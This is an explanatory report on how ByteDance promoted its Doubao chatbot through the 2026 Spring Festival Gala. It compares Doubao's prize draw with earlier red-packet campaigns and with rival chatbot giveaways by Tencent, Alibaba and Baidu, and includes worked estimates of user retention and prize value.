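# How ByteDance's Doubao promotion won the 2026 Spring Festival user battle

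## Doubao, the New Year gala and digital red packets before 2026

Doubao is an AI chatbot app from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and its mainland counterpart, Douyin. It answers questions, writes text, makes images and holds spoken conversations, and by the end of 2025 it had more users than any other chatbot in China. In February 2026 ByteDance promoted it through the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year's Eve variety show of the state broadcaster, China Media Group (CCTV). ByteDance offered cash and more than 100,000 prizes during the broadcast, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026), while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu ran costly giveaways for their own chatbots. Chinese technology companies had been buying users at New Year for about a decade, mostly with digital "red packets", the app version of the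 small gifts of money that families give at the holiday. The results of those earlier campaigns are a fair guide to what such a promotion can do.

### How Doubao came to lead

ByteDance began testing Doubao internally in June 2023 and released it two months later, according to *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*, KrASIA's English version of a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Doubao came out after Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, but before the startup Moonshot AI's Kimi (October 2023) and Tencent's Yuanbao (May 2024).

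By the spring of 2024, Doubao had passed Ernie in iPhone downloads. Zhang (2024), in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, cited the app-data firm Sensor Tower, which counted almost 9 million for Doubao in the year to April and 8 million for Ernie. Sensor Tower put Doubao's monthly users at a little over 4 million, while ByteDance reported 26 million. Much of that gap is probably because Sensor Tower covered only Apple's system, while ByteDance counted phones and computers together.

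ByteDance also uses the name Doubao for the AI model behind the app, which it sells to businesses through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. In May 2024 it priced the top version at 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and claimed this was 99 percent below the industry average. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reported that Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within days. The price war was over business customers, and the Doubao app was free to use both before and after it.

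Doubao could reach people through Douyin, an advantage that a startup like Moonshot lacked. Sacra's *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem* describes how ByteDance began testing access to Doubao from inside Douyin in late 2024 and early 2025, placing the chatbot in direct messages and in the sidebar next to videos. Douyin had about 880 million monthly users in January 2025, so many people could come across Doubao without looking for it. It is much harder to say how many of them became regular users of the separate app. Some may have used the chatbot only inside Douyin, where a count of the Doubao app could miss them.

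Doubao also gained users from DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that broke through in early 2025 and then faded. By August 2025 Doubao had 157 million monthly users, 6.6 percent more than in July, while DeepSeek was losing share, according to figures from the data firm QuestMobile in Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. Sacra's *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win* cites QuestMobile data showing that about 40 percent of users who left DeepSeek went to Doubao. It credits Doubao's voice chat and image creation as well as its connection to Douyin. 36Kr pointed to crazes such as a "three-frame collage" photo feature, which it linked to millions of downloads a day.

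### Daily, weekly and monthly users

Daily active users (DAU) are the number of different people who open an app at least once on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the equivalent numbers for a week and a month. Someone who opens an app six times a day throughout March adds one to each day's DAU and one to March's MAU.

Suppose an app has ten users in a four-week month. Two open it every day, three open it only on Saturdays, and five open it once, on a Monday when the app runs a lottery. DAU is 2 on an ordinary Tuesday, 7 on the lottery Monday, and 2 again the next day, and it averages 2.6 over the 28 days. WAU is 10 in the lottery week and 5 in each of the other weeks, and MAU is 10. If the company took an ordinary weekday as the baseline (the level of use before a promotion), it could truthfully announce that the lottery had multiplied its daily users by three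 and a half. If it took a Saturday, the increase would be 40 percent.

Retention is the share of new users who still use the app after a fixed period. If one of the five lottery players had opened the app again the following Monday, seven-day retention would have been 20 percent. A peak in DAU does not measure retention, because it counts both people who would have used the app anyway and people who will never return.

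A company can count its users from its own logs, but everyone else depends on trackers, outside firms that estimate the numbers, often from a panel of phones whose owners have agreed to share which apps they open. The South Korean tracker WiseApp is unusually open about its method. Its *Data Collection Method* describes a panel of more than 80,000 people, which the firm scales up to the whole country using census data, a survey of internet use and the market shares of phone operating systems. If a panel of 80,000 stood for 40 million phone owners, each member would represent 500 people, so 1,000 members opening a chatbot on a given day would become an estimate of 500,000 daily users. WiseApp collects this data directly only from Android phones and infers iPhone use from people of similar age and sex.

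Others use the same method with different data. Similarweb's *Daily Active Users (App)* mentions several weighted data sources, again scaled to a country's mobile users. The Chinese firm iResearch counts devices instead of people, and its *中国移动互联网流量季度报告* (2026) gives a total of 1.46 billion for March 2026, more than China's population. QuestMobile supplied most of the 2025 figures for Doubao. Its *Company Profile* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among its clients but does not explain the firm's counting method. Panels are probably most accurate on ordinary days. On a holiday night, an app may draw people quite unlike its usual users, which makes scaling errors more likely.

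### Doubao's position in December 2025

Doubao had 155 million weekly users in December 2025, nearly twice DeepSeek's total, according to QuestMobile figures reported in KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025). Yuanbao, Ant Group's AQ and Alibaba's Qwen were the other apps in the top five. 36Kr reported the same month, citing several unnamed sources, that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users, and Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Doubao App Surpasses 100 Million Daily Active Users* (2025) carried the news on 26 December.

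A ByteDance insider told 36Kr that Doubao had needed less marketing money than any other ByteDance product of its size, but gave no amount. Tencent had spent nearly 6 billion yuan (about $840 million) advertising its Yuanbao app by July, according to the ad tracker AppGrowing. The insider's claim is plausible, but a marketing budget might not include the value of exposure inside Douyin, which ByteDance could give its own app for free.

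The daily and weekly figures are a little hard to reconcile. If Doubao had 100 million daily users and 155 million weekly users, each weekly user would have opened it on four or five days that week on average, which is high for a chatbot but possible. Or ByteDance's sources may have counted more kinds of use than QuestMobile did, such as use on computers. The discrepancy matters because, according to one tracker, Doubao did not pass 100 million daily users until February 2026, during the promotion.

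Some people inside ByteDance were less pleased with the growth. They told 36Kr that the app had no clear way to make money and that the computing needed to answer so many users' questions was expensive. Despite these concerns, ByteDance's Volcano Engine had become the Gala's exclusive AI cloud partner for 2026 by late December.

### Why technology companies pay for the Gala

Meng wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that watching at least part of the Gala has been a national habit since 1983. CCTV claimed 1.17 billion viewers for the 2019 show. But 王 (2015), in *2015 央視春晚收視觀察*, put the 2015 television audience at about 690 million, the lowest in eight years of published ratings, with some 40 million more watching online. Even so, few other programs could offer advertisers an audience of similar size.

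The gala's sponsors have changed with the economy. Campaign Asia's *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship* (2019) lists makers of watches, bicycles and sewing machines in the 1980s, then home appliances and liquor in the 1990s. In 2015 CCTV created a new sponsorship, the red-packet partner, and internet companies have competed for it since. WeChat had it first, followed by Alipay for two years and the shopping app Taobao in 2018.

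The partnership is attractive because it is exclusive. SCMP's *Baidu seeks to play catch up in mobile app race* explained before the 2019 show that viewers can get the cash offered during the program only through the partner's app. The hosts tell a national audience, sitting at home with phones in hand, to open that app immediately, whereas people who see an ordinary commercial have to remember the product until they next need it.

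WeChat set the example that others later wanted to repeat. At set moments in the 2015 Gala, viewers shook their phones to collect a share of 500 million sponsored red packets, each holding a random sum. To move the money to a bank or send their own packets, they had to enter bank details. According to Chan and Segal's *Games, Memes, and Giveaways* (2020), WeChat's owner, Tencent, paid just $8 million for the sponsorship and gained the payment credentials of more than 200 million users. Deep News' *Lunar New Year Red Packets Exceed 8 Billion* reports that users added the 200 million bank cards over three months, which sounds more likely than a single evening.

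Those card credentials were useful to WeChat even if the user didn't touch its wallet for weeks, because the card stayed linked. A chatbot gets nothing comparable from a first visit, so it needs new users to come back. Later sponsors promoting search and video apps had the same problem.

### How many users Baidu and Kuaishou kept

Baidu took the slot in 2019 to get more people to open its search app. Its campaign ran for eight days and ended with four rounds of play during the show. Campaign Asia, using company data, reported that daily users rose from 160 million to 300 million and that Baidu gave away 1.9 billion yuan (about $282 million at the time). Some reports give lower totals, such as Yicai Global's 900 million yuan, which covers only the night of the show. Baidu also copied WeChat's bank-card requirement. Caixin Global's *China's Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital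 Red Envelopes* (2019) noted that winners had to provide personal information and link a card to Baidu's financial affiliate before they could withdraw money.

Judging by Baidu's results, its app kept roughly 9 percent of the increase in daily users from the night of the Gala. The app had 161 million daily users in December 2018, according to Baidu's *BIDU Q4 2018 Earnings Call*, and 174 million in March 2019, the month after the Gala, according to the company's quarterly results (Baidu, 2019). The number rose by about 139 million for the night, and in March it was 13 million above the December level.

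Even 9 percent is a high estimate. Baidu's app was already growing at 24 percent a year in December, and at that rate it would have reached about 169 million daily users by March without the Gala. The campaign would then account for about 5 million daily users, or 4 percent of the jump. This calculation is rough, because daily user counts do not track individuals and some newcomers may have become weekly users. But Baidu's growth had also been speeding up before the holiday, so the true effect on daily use could just as well be smaller.

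Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the giveaway a success. The company then reported a net loss of 327 million yuan for the quarter, its first since listing in 2005 (Liao, *Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since Listing*, 2019). Its finance chief, Herman Yu, attributed the loss to the Gala campaign and to larger losses at iQiyi, Baidu's video service (*BIDU Q1 2019 Earnings Call*, 2019). The red packets alone cost Baidu about 146 yuan for each of the 13 million extra daily users, or 380 yuan each if the campaign brought in only 5 million of them.

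In February 2026, Deep News cited experts who thought that fewer than 20 percent of people who come only for red packets remain after seven days, and perhaps under 5 percent after thirty. The article gives no data for this, though Baidu's experience is consistent with it.

Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video, looks at first like a counterexample. It wanted 300 million daily users before New Year 2020 and reportedly set aside 4 billion yuan to get them (Song, *Tencent-backed Kuaishou plans to spend USD 565 million on marketing*). During the Gala it gave out 1 billion yuan in five rounds and counted 63.9 billion "engagements", according to its announcement that night (Kuaishou, 2020). A month later, CnTechPost's *Kuaishou says its daily active users has exceeded 300 million* (2020) reported the company's claim to have passed its target.

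Kuaishou announced 300 million daily users more than a year before its quarterly average reached that level. It averaged 206.4 million in the last three months of 2019 (Kuaishou, 2021). Kuaishou's *Interim Report 2021* (2021) gives averages of 262.1 million for April to June 2020 and 293.2 million for the same months of 2021. Still, the gain of about 56 million between the end of 2019 and the following spring was far better than Baidu's result.

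But the 2020 holiday also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 outbreak, when people across China were stuck at home. According to QuestMobile figures in China Film Insider's *Short Video, Gaming App Usage Surged During Holiday* (2020), daily users of all short-video apps rose from 492 million in early January to 574 million over the ten-day holiday. Kuaishou averaged 227 million, up 35 percent on the previous year's holiday. Douyin, which was not the Gala's red-packet partner, was up 39 percent. Douyin ran its own giveaways that year, so the comparison is not clean, but its growth makes it hard to credit the Gala with many of the users Kuaishou kept.

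ByteDance's turn came in 2021, when Douyin was the gala's exclusive red-packet partner. The main Douyin app reached 580 million daily users on New Year's Eve, 11 February, according to China Internet Watch. That was its peak for the quarter.

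## The Gala contract and the rivals' giveaways, December 2025 to mid-February 2026

ByteDance returned to the Gala five years after Douyin was its red-packet partner. On 28 December 2025, at a Beijing event to announce the show's regional stages, China Media Group named Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, its exclusive AI cloud partner. Volcano Engine was to support the programs, the online interaction and the live stream, according to *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* (Zhang and Xing, 2025). Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* (2025) covered the company's own announcement a day later, but cited earlier media reports that Doubao would offer interactive features to viewers.

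The Gala contract was not available to ByteDance's rivals, so they spent on giveaways instead. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba together promised 4.5 billion yuan (about $650 million), according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year* (Jones, 2026). All three started before ByteDance had announced any prizes.

### What the partnership covered

ByteDance did four kinds of technical work for the gala, according to Stock News' *AI Takes Center Stage at Horse Year Gala with "Doubao" Cameo* (2026). The Doubao model helped create the stage visuals and improved the performing robots' speech. Volcano Engine's computing platform ran viewers' requests to the Doubao app during the show, and its speech-recognition software wrote live subtitles for the Douyin stream. China Media Group supplied the audience, and its hosts told viewers to open the app.

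Some of the work took shape only after the announcement. According to Cheng Zi's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*, the directors asked ByteDance about a month before the broadcast to animate a still ink painting of horses in the style of the painter Xu Beihong. ByteDance was then about 30 percent of the way through training Seedance 2.0, the video model it would use, and its engineers could not guarantee a result.

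Earlier internet sponsors mainly had to handle huge numbers of taps. During the 2021 Gala, for example, Volcano Engine handled 70.3 billion red-packet interactions on Douyin. A Volcano Engine executive told 36Kr that a red-packet request takes less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a measure of processing power), while generating an AI visual takes about ten TOPS. By those figures, an AI visual needs at least 100,000 times as much computing power as a red packet, which probably helps explain why a cloud company held the contract. Volcano Engine also had its own services to sell, and Cheng Zi suggests that a good experience with Doubao could lead companies to buy them.

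ByteDance had bought the exclusive AI role at the Gala, which kept Qwen, Yuanbao and Ernie from holding the same position on the country's most-watched show. Three other internet platforms also had official roles, Stock News reported. Kuaishou carried the show live and on demand. Bilibili, a video site, was the exclusive platform for comments that scroll across the screen, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu gave out three rounds of "little red boxes" during its live stream. None was there to promote a leading chatbot. The contract is not public, so it is hard to know whether it also restricted rivals' ordinary advertising.

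Alibaba and Baidu turned to the regional broadcasters, which stage their own galas. Alibaba's Qwen became the exclusive sponsor of the shows on Shanghai's Dragon TV and the Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan channels, and Baidu became "chief AI partner" of Beijing's. Zheng pointed out in *ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Target Lunar New Year TV Galas* that the bigger provincial galas draw large national audiences. But Alibaba's audience was split across several evenings, while ByteDance had one enormous audience on New Year's Eve.

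No price for the partnership appears to be public. Ma Jinnan (2026), in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations*, wrote that ByteDance "was bound to spend heavily" on the slot and that a bidding contest would not have been cost-effective for Tencent, but gave no figures. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's report mentions nearly 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), but that sum was for all of ByteDance's AI development and partnerships in 2026, so it is a poor guide to the price of the Gala deal. The $8 million that Tencent reportedly paid in 2015 isn't much help either, because it was for a different kind of sponsorship in a much younger market.

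### Baidu's and Tencent's red packets

Baidu moved first. From 26 January to 12 March, people who used Ernie inside the Baidu app had a chance at a share of 500 million yuan, according to 李 and 张 (2026), in *田丰:马年春节“十亿元红包”,抢夺AI电商新入口!*. The largest packets were worth 10,000 yuan. Baidu had given away nearly four times as much in eight days for the 2019 Gala. The new campaign was easier to join, because the chatbot was inside a search app that well over 100 million people already opened every day, so they did not have to download anything or learn a new product. The drawback is that someone who tries Ernie this way is still primarily a user of Baidu's search app.

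Tencent had a harder task because Yuanbao was a separate app with 20.84 million weekly users at the end of 2025, less than a seventh of Doubao's total, according to the QuestMobile figures that Ma Jinnan cites. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told employees in January that the company hoped to recreate the success of WeChat's red packets 11 years earlier. Its budget was 1 billion yuan, twice what WeChat had handed out during the 2015 Gala. This time Tencent had no television hosts to tell people what to do, so it relied on people's friends to tell them.

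The campaign opened in the early hours of 1 February. Anyone could collect a basic packet in Yuanbao without completing a task. Each friend who accepted an invitation then earned the sender one more draw (Huang, 2026, *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*). The top packets were again worth 10,000 yuan. Friends who accepted could earn draws the same way, so they also had a reason to send the link on. The obvious place to send it was WeChat, which Tencent also owns.

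Yuanbao reached first place among free apps in Apple's Chinese store that same day. The giveaway also filled WeChat with messages announcing that somebody had sent you a cash red packet. Ma Jinnan describes them flooding work chats, neighborhood groups and alumni groups, where administrators removed members for spamming. Some people set up "mutual-aid groups" for trading links, to keep their other conversations readable.

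WeChat had long banned outside companies from rewarding people for sharing links, and users soon asked why Tencent's own chatbot should be an exception. The news site The Paper reported on 2 February that Tencent had defended the design in an internal letter, arguing that the campaign was fundamentally different from the promotions WeChat blocked because the basic packet came with no conditions. That was true of the basic packet, but the argument was much less convincing for the extra draws, which people could earn only by bringing in others.

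On 4 February, the first day users could withdraw their winnings, WeChat blocked Yuanbao's links. Anyone who tapped one saw a notice that the page induced people to share or follow. WeChat said it had received complaints that Yuanbao's tasks and red packets pushed users to post links frequently in groups, which disrupted the platform and harassed other people. Users could still take part by copying the link into a browser, and Yuanbao promised to change its sharing system as soon as possible.

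Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign, and it certainly added an inconvenience when Tencent most needed things to be easy. The download charts are mixed evidence of this. Yuanbao had fallen to sixth in Apple's store by 10 February, according to Caixin Global, but Alibaba had launched a much larger giveaway by then, so WeChat's decision may not have been the main cause. Yuanbao was back in the top four a week later, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026).

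### Alibaba's free tea

Alibaba announced its "Spring Festival Treat Plan" on 2 February and pledged 3 billion yuan (about $430 million), three times Tencent's budget (Reuters, *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push*, 2026). The pledge covered free orders as well as cash. Alibaba wanted people to buy something by talking to Qwen, not just tap a link.

From 6 February, anyone who downloaded or updated the Qwen app could get a 25-yuan voucher, roughly the price of a milk tea. To spend it, they told Qwen what they wanted and the chatbot placed the order with a shop. More than 300,000 beverage shops took part, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) adds that people could also spend the voucher on New Year goods at Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid-delivery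 service. Alibaba rewarded both the inviter and the person invited, and anyone who brought in three friends in a day entered a draw for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. From 13 February, a second wave offered cash packets of up to 2,888 yuan.

Users placed 5 million orders in the first five hours and more than 10 million in nine. If each of those 10 million orders used a full voucher, they cost Alibaba 250 million yuan, a twelfth of the budget. Parts of the app stopped working, and Alibaba told Yicai it was "urgently adding resources". Delivery riders queued outside tea shops. By 9 February Qwen had temporarily stopped issuing coupons and was asking customers for patience, according to MEXC's *Alibaba’s overloaded AI chatbot stops issuing coupons, asks shoppers for patience* (2026). Alibaba had meanwhile extended the campaign to the end of the month.

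WeChat blocked Qwen's links on the first day too. It also closed off an obvious workaround by disabling the copying of Qwen's invitation text, according to TRT World's *AI driving New Year consumer demand in China* (2026). WeChat gave much the same reason as it had for Yuanbao, saying that cash promotions encouraged constant sharing, which spoiled the experience for users and could amount to harassment. Chen reported that WeChat had blocked similar links from Baidu.

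Tencent had already blocked Yuanbao's links, so it could say that it was treating everyone alike. But it had let those links circulate freely for three days, including a weekend day when Yuanbao climbed to the top of the charts, and it blocked Qwen's in less than a day. Even so, Alibaba probably suffered less from the block than Tencent did, because the voucher was worth having even without inviting a friend, and on 6 February Alibaba's problem was too many customers.

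### The regulator's summons

On Friday 13 February, three days before the Gala, China's State Administration for Market Regulation called in seven platform companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. Cheng Yu (2026) reported in *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* that the regulator told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, pricing, consumer rights and e-commerce. It also told them to strengthen internal compliance, keep their promotions within the rules and stop "cutthroat competition", meaning rivalry that reduces profits and produces little innovation.

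The regulator's complaint seems to have gone beyond the chatbot giveaways, since its list included JD.com and Meituan, which had small parts in the AI contest and large ones in the price war over food delivery. The regulator had already called in both companies, along with the delivery service Ele.me, in May and July 2025, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). On 14 February the regulator also published antitrust guidelines for platforms that covered exclusive arrangements and below-cost pricing, among other matters. China's leaders had a further reason to dislike giveaways such as free tea, because prices were falling across the economy. Asia Society noted that official commentaries had begun to call for a "reasonable price recovery".

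The summons had little visible effect on the holiday campaigns. Accounts of the meeting mention no fines or order to stop. Qwen's second wave began on the day of the talks, and ByteDance held its prize draw as planned. The companies may have toned down offers they had not yet announced, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### Competing to be the first app people open

All these companies wanted their chatbot to become what Chinese analysts call an "entry point", the app a person opens first to look something up, order dinner or book a train. Search engines held that position on desktop computers, and WeChat nearly did so on phones. According to Asia Society, the owner of an AI entry point can earn money from what people do through the app and use the record of their requests to improve the model. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the Global Times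 that the winner would be whichever company first got people into the habit of asking AI before anything else.

The holiday was a good time to attract new users. About 515 million people in China, or 36.5 percent of the population, had used generative AI by June 2025, and many of the rest were older or lived in smaller cities. At New Year they would be with younger relatives who could show them how to use an app. The companies also had in mind the example of DeepSeek, which had become famous over the previous year's holiday, though with a new model rather than cash.

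Tian Feng, a former head of the AI company SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, gave a more specific reason in the same report by 李 and 张. Tian argued that red packets lead people to connect their digital wallets to a chatbot, so later purchases go through easily. Connecting wallets is the closest any of the 2026 campaigns came to WeChat's success with bank cards. The argument fits Qwen best, because someone who had ordered one tea through Qwen had already done most of what Alibaba wanted them to do again. Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) says the plan aimed to make shopping through AI a habit.

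Ma Jinnan thought that Tencent, at least, had misread why its own WeChat red packets lasted. After the Gala, people could keep sending money to friends, and they soon paid in shops with the same wallet. Yuanbao mainly answered questions. Tencent was using the cash to steer new users towards Yuanbao Party, a new group-chat feature with an AI member, but Ma Jinnan doubted that anyone would move a family chat there. A shopper can switch delivery apps for a discount without anyone else's agreement, but a group chat moves only if the whole group does, and everyone in it already has WeChat.

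This seems right about Yuanbao, and it also shows why Qwen's offer was better designed. Ma Jinnan accepts that subsidies can work for simple transactions, and ordering tea is one. But a person who switches apps for a free drink may switch back for the next one, as Alibaba had learned from years of food-delivery price wars. In mid-February, Wu Jia, who runs Qwen's consumer business, said it was uncertain whether AI would become an entry point for internet traffic, or whether entry points would continue to exist. Wu had no doubt, though, that people would use AI more in daily life.

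Alibaba could gain sales from shoppers who stayed with Qwen. But the worry inside ByteDance that Doubao had no clear way to make money applied to other question-answering chatbots too, since Chinese companies had not yet worked out how to get people to pay for AI, as The Information's *China’s AI Giveaway War* observed that week. Asia Society warned that if users left when the subsidies ended, the campaigns would amount to an expensive way to buy traffic. Kaiyuan Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expected sharp rises in downloads and daily users, but those rises would not show whether the users would return.

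The case for ByteDance's approach rested partly on trust. The newsletter writer aiproem argued in *Part III* that appearing in the Gala signals to "the average uncle and aunties" that a brand and its technology are safe to use. A voucher can't provide that assurance. The advantage is plausible among people who had never tried a chatbot, but the argument was published after the show and without survey or usage data. The writer also wanted to see whether holiday habits would last through the next 90 days.

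Unlike its rivals, Doubao had a lead to protect as well as new users to win, and that lead looked less secure in the second week of February than it had in December. On 10 February, with Qwen still first in Apple's App Store and Doubao second, ByteDance announced what it would give away at the Gala.

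## Doubao's prize draw and how it worked, 10 to 15 February

In its "Doubao Celebrates New Year" campaign, ByteDance promised cash red packets of up to 8,888 yuan and more than 100,000 technology products. People could draw for cash in the Doubao app from the evening of 13 February, and they would get three more draws, for products as well as cash, during the Gala on 16 February.

ByteDance advertised a number of prizes, whereas Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had each advertised a total in yuan. Reports of ByteDance's announcement give no budget for the cash or the products. Its largest red packet was slightly smaller than the 10,000 yuan offered by Baidu and Tencent, so the cash alone would not have made Doubao stand out.

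### Making greetings to win red packets

The campaign page opened in the app on 10 February. It offered New Year portraits and avatars, greeting cards, videos and spoken greetings from celebrities, according to GMT8 Press' *officially joins the Spring Festival AI Red Packet War*. ByteDance added the lottery at 8 p.m. on 13 February. Users who made something with one of these features could then draw for a red packet, and winners could withdraw the money.

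Most of the wins people reported were between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. Common amounts included 1.66 and 1.88 yuan (six and eight are lucky numbers in China). A few people posted screenshots of 66.6 or 88.8 yuan, and Deep News described the chance of winning the top prize as extremely low. People are more likely to share large wins, so the typical win may have been smaller than these reports suggest. Fourteen red packets of 1.88 yuan would be worth slightly more than one of Qwen's 25-yuan vouchers.

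With prizes of this size, the greetings probably attracted people as much as the money did. People send dozens of messages at New Year anyway, and Doubao could make a portrait or card to go with them.

The task also did more for ByteDance than a plain handout like Yuanbao's basic red packet would have. Doubao's users had to generate something, so even people who came only for the cash saw a narrow part of what the app could do. But someone who made one festive avatar had not necessarily learned to ask Doubao about homework or a recipe, and had no reason to make another avatar in March.

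The reported rules did not reward people for inviting friends. Wallstreetcn's *DouBao's entry has made the Spring Festival AI competition even more intense* contrasted ByteDance's reliance on the Gala with the invitation schemes of other chatbots, whose links WeChat had already blocked. ByteDance had less to fear from WeChat because Doubao's users had no cash links to post in group chats. They could still send relatives greetings made with Doubao, which was a kind of free advertising.

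For the Gala, ByteDance planned three rounds of draws. Viewers would go to the same page in the app and open a "lucky bag", which might contain a product or a cash red packet. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance shows off its ChatGPT in the spring node* (2026), published the day after the show, adds that viewers had to generate an image or some text with Doubao to receive anything. Anyone who had made a portrait on 13 February already had the app, knew where the page was and had done the task once, so the first phase prepared them for the Gala, whether or not ByteDance intended it to.

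### Robots, rice cookers and two cars

ByteDance said there were 17 kinds of product. Press reports name ten of them:

- robots from Unitree and from Noetix (Songyan Power in Chinese)
- robot dogs from MagicLab
- 3D printers from Bambu Lab
- drones from DJI
- projectors from XGIMI, which appear in Deep News' *Doubao Enters Spring Festival AI Red Packet Competition* (2026)
- smartwatches from Xiaomi
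- rice cookers from Supor
- the right to use an Audi E5 Sportback or a Mercedes-Benz CLA, both electric cars

ByteDance said all of these products worked with the Doubao model. The reports give the most detail on the Unitree robot, which used a Doubao language model to work out what to say, a speech model to say it in a more human tone, and a vision model to interpret what its cameras saw. The two cars had in-car assistants that ran on Doubao, according to a summary attached to Caixin Global's report. It is less clear what the model did for a rice cooker, since "integrated with Doubao" could mean anything from a voice assistant in the product to a recipe feature in its phone app. The reports do not explain how most of the prizes used Doubao.

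The prizes came from companies that were already customers of the Doubao model, according to GMT8 Press, so the draw advertised ByteDance's business services as well as its chatbot. ByteDance said that more than 100 business customers had each used over a trillion tokens by the end of 2025. An employee told GMT8 Press that the company wanted to create a "collective memory" of AI at New Year and to show that AI could serve many industries, not just power one or two apps.

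The manufacturers also stood to gain publicity from a nationwide promotion, so they may have supplied some of the prizes at a discount or for free. ByteDance's arrangements with them are not public, but any discounts would mean the draw cost less than the products' shop prices suggest.

Gadgets were also a timely choice of prize. Xinhua's *Tech gadgets become new must-haves for Chinese New Year* (2026) described a shift from traditional presents, like health supplements and delicacies, to drones and AI glasses. One shopper in Shenzhen was carrying three drones for relatives back home. Government subsidies had helped, with some smart glasses selling at half price. ByteDance's prizes included things many families were already thinking of buying, and a few, like the humanoid robots, that hardly anyone would buy for themselves.

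The cars attracted the most misleading coverage. The announcement offered only the right to use the Audi and Mercedes cars, according to Wallstreetcn and GMT8 Press, neither of which gives the length of the loan or the number of people who could win one. CNBC's *China's tech titans are giving away money and cars* (2026) put the cars in its headline on 13 February. Semafor's *AI promotions lure Chinese users* later reported that companies "gave away cars", and The Information listed electric cars among the "tech gifts".

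The wording is probably due to China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which limits the top prize in a promotional draw to 50,000 yuan, much less than the price of either car. Lending a car can stay under the limit if the loan is short enough. The same limit would apply to the robots, so the most expensive models were unlikely prizes.

ByteDance said after the Gala that it had distributed 100,000 technology products, according to a summary attached to Caixin's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). The summary does not include the number of each product distributed, such as robots or rice cookers.

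### What a place in the draw was worth

The expected value of a draw is the average amount won per entrant, including those who win nothing. It equals the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize.

Suppose that the 100,000 products were worth 1.5 billion yuan altogether and that 144.5 million people entered, all with the same chance. The average product would be worth 15,000 yuan, and each person would have a 1 in 1,445 chance of winning one, so the expected value would be 15,000 divided by 1,445, or about 10 yuan. It would be the same with 10,000 products worth 150,000 yuan each, because the expected value is the total value of the prizes divided by the number of entrants.

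The figure of 1.5 billion yuan is almost certainly too high. AI Productivity's *China's AI Companies Spent $1.1B Buying Users During Lunar New Year* gives about that sum ($215 million) for ByteDance's entire campaign, including the Gala partnership. An average of 15,000 yuan per prize is also hard to believe for a list that includes watches and rice cookers. A more ordinary mix, invented here for illustration, might be 95,000 products at 1,000 yuan each and 5,000 at 20,000 yuan each, for a total of 195 million yuan. The total depends heavily on the share of expensive prizes.

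The number of entrants is also uncertain. Pan and Goh reported for Reuters that the tracker AICPB counted more than 100 million daily users on 16 February. The table shows the results for both values and both numbers of entrants.

| Total value of products | People entering | Average product | Chance of a product | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion yuan | 144.5 million | 15,000 yuan | 1 in 1,445 | 10.4 yuan |
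| 1.5 billion yuan | 100 million | 15,000 yuan | 1 in 1,000 | 15 yuan |
| 195 million yuan | 144.5 million | 1,950 yuan | 1 in 1,445 | 1.3 yuan |
| 195 million yuan | 100 million | 1,950 yuan | 1 in 1,000 | 2 yuan |

These figures leave out the cash red packets, which would raise the expected value. They also assume that everyone who used the app that day entered all three rounds. If only half of them entered the draw, the chance of winning and the expected value would both double. A viewer who entered only one round would have had a lower chance than the table shows, 1 in 4,335 if the products were split evenly between the rounds and 144.5 million people entered each.

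Even the highest average payout in the table is well below the 25 yuan of a single Qwen voucher. With 144.5 million people entering, ByteDance would have needed products worth 3.6 billion yuan to match one voucher per person, more than Alibaba's whole budget. Wallstreetcn adds that Qwen users could collect up to 21 vouchers, worth 525 yuan, by inviting new users. The comparison slightly overstates the value of Alibaba's offer, because a voucher is worth less than its face value to someone who didn't want tea or groceries, but Qwen's average payout was still higher.

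### Why ByteDance chose a raffle

Most people will often pay more for a small chance of a large prize than that chance is worth on average, which is how lotteries make money. If ByteDance had divided 1.5 billion yuan equally among 144.5 million people, each would have received about 10 yuan, not enough for a milk tea. Few people would install an app for that. A chance to win a robot is more exciting, especially when entry is free and everyone in the room is trying at the same time.

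Winners are also good publicity. At odds of 1 in 1,445, a town where 14,450 people entered would have about ten winners, so quite a few people would know a winner or know someone who did. People are more likely to talk about a neighbor's robot dog than about a free drink. The cars made headlines around the world before anyone had won anything, even though ByteDance was only lending them.

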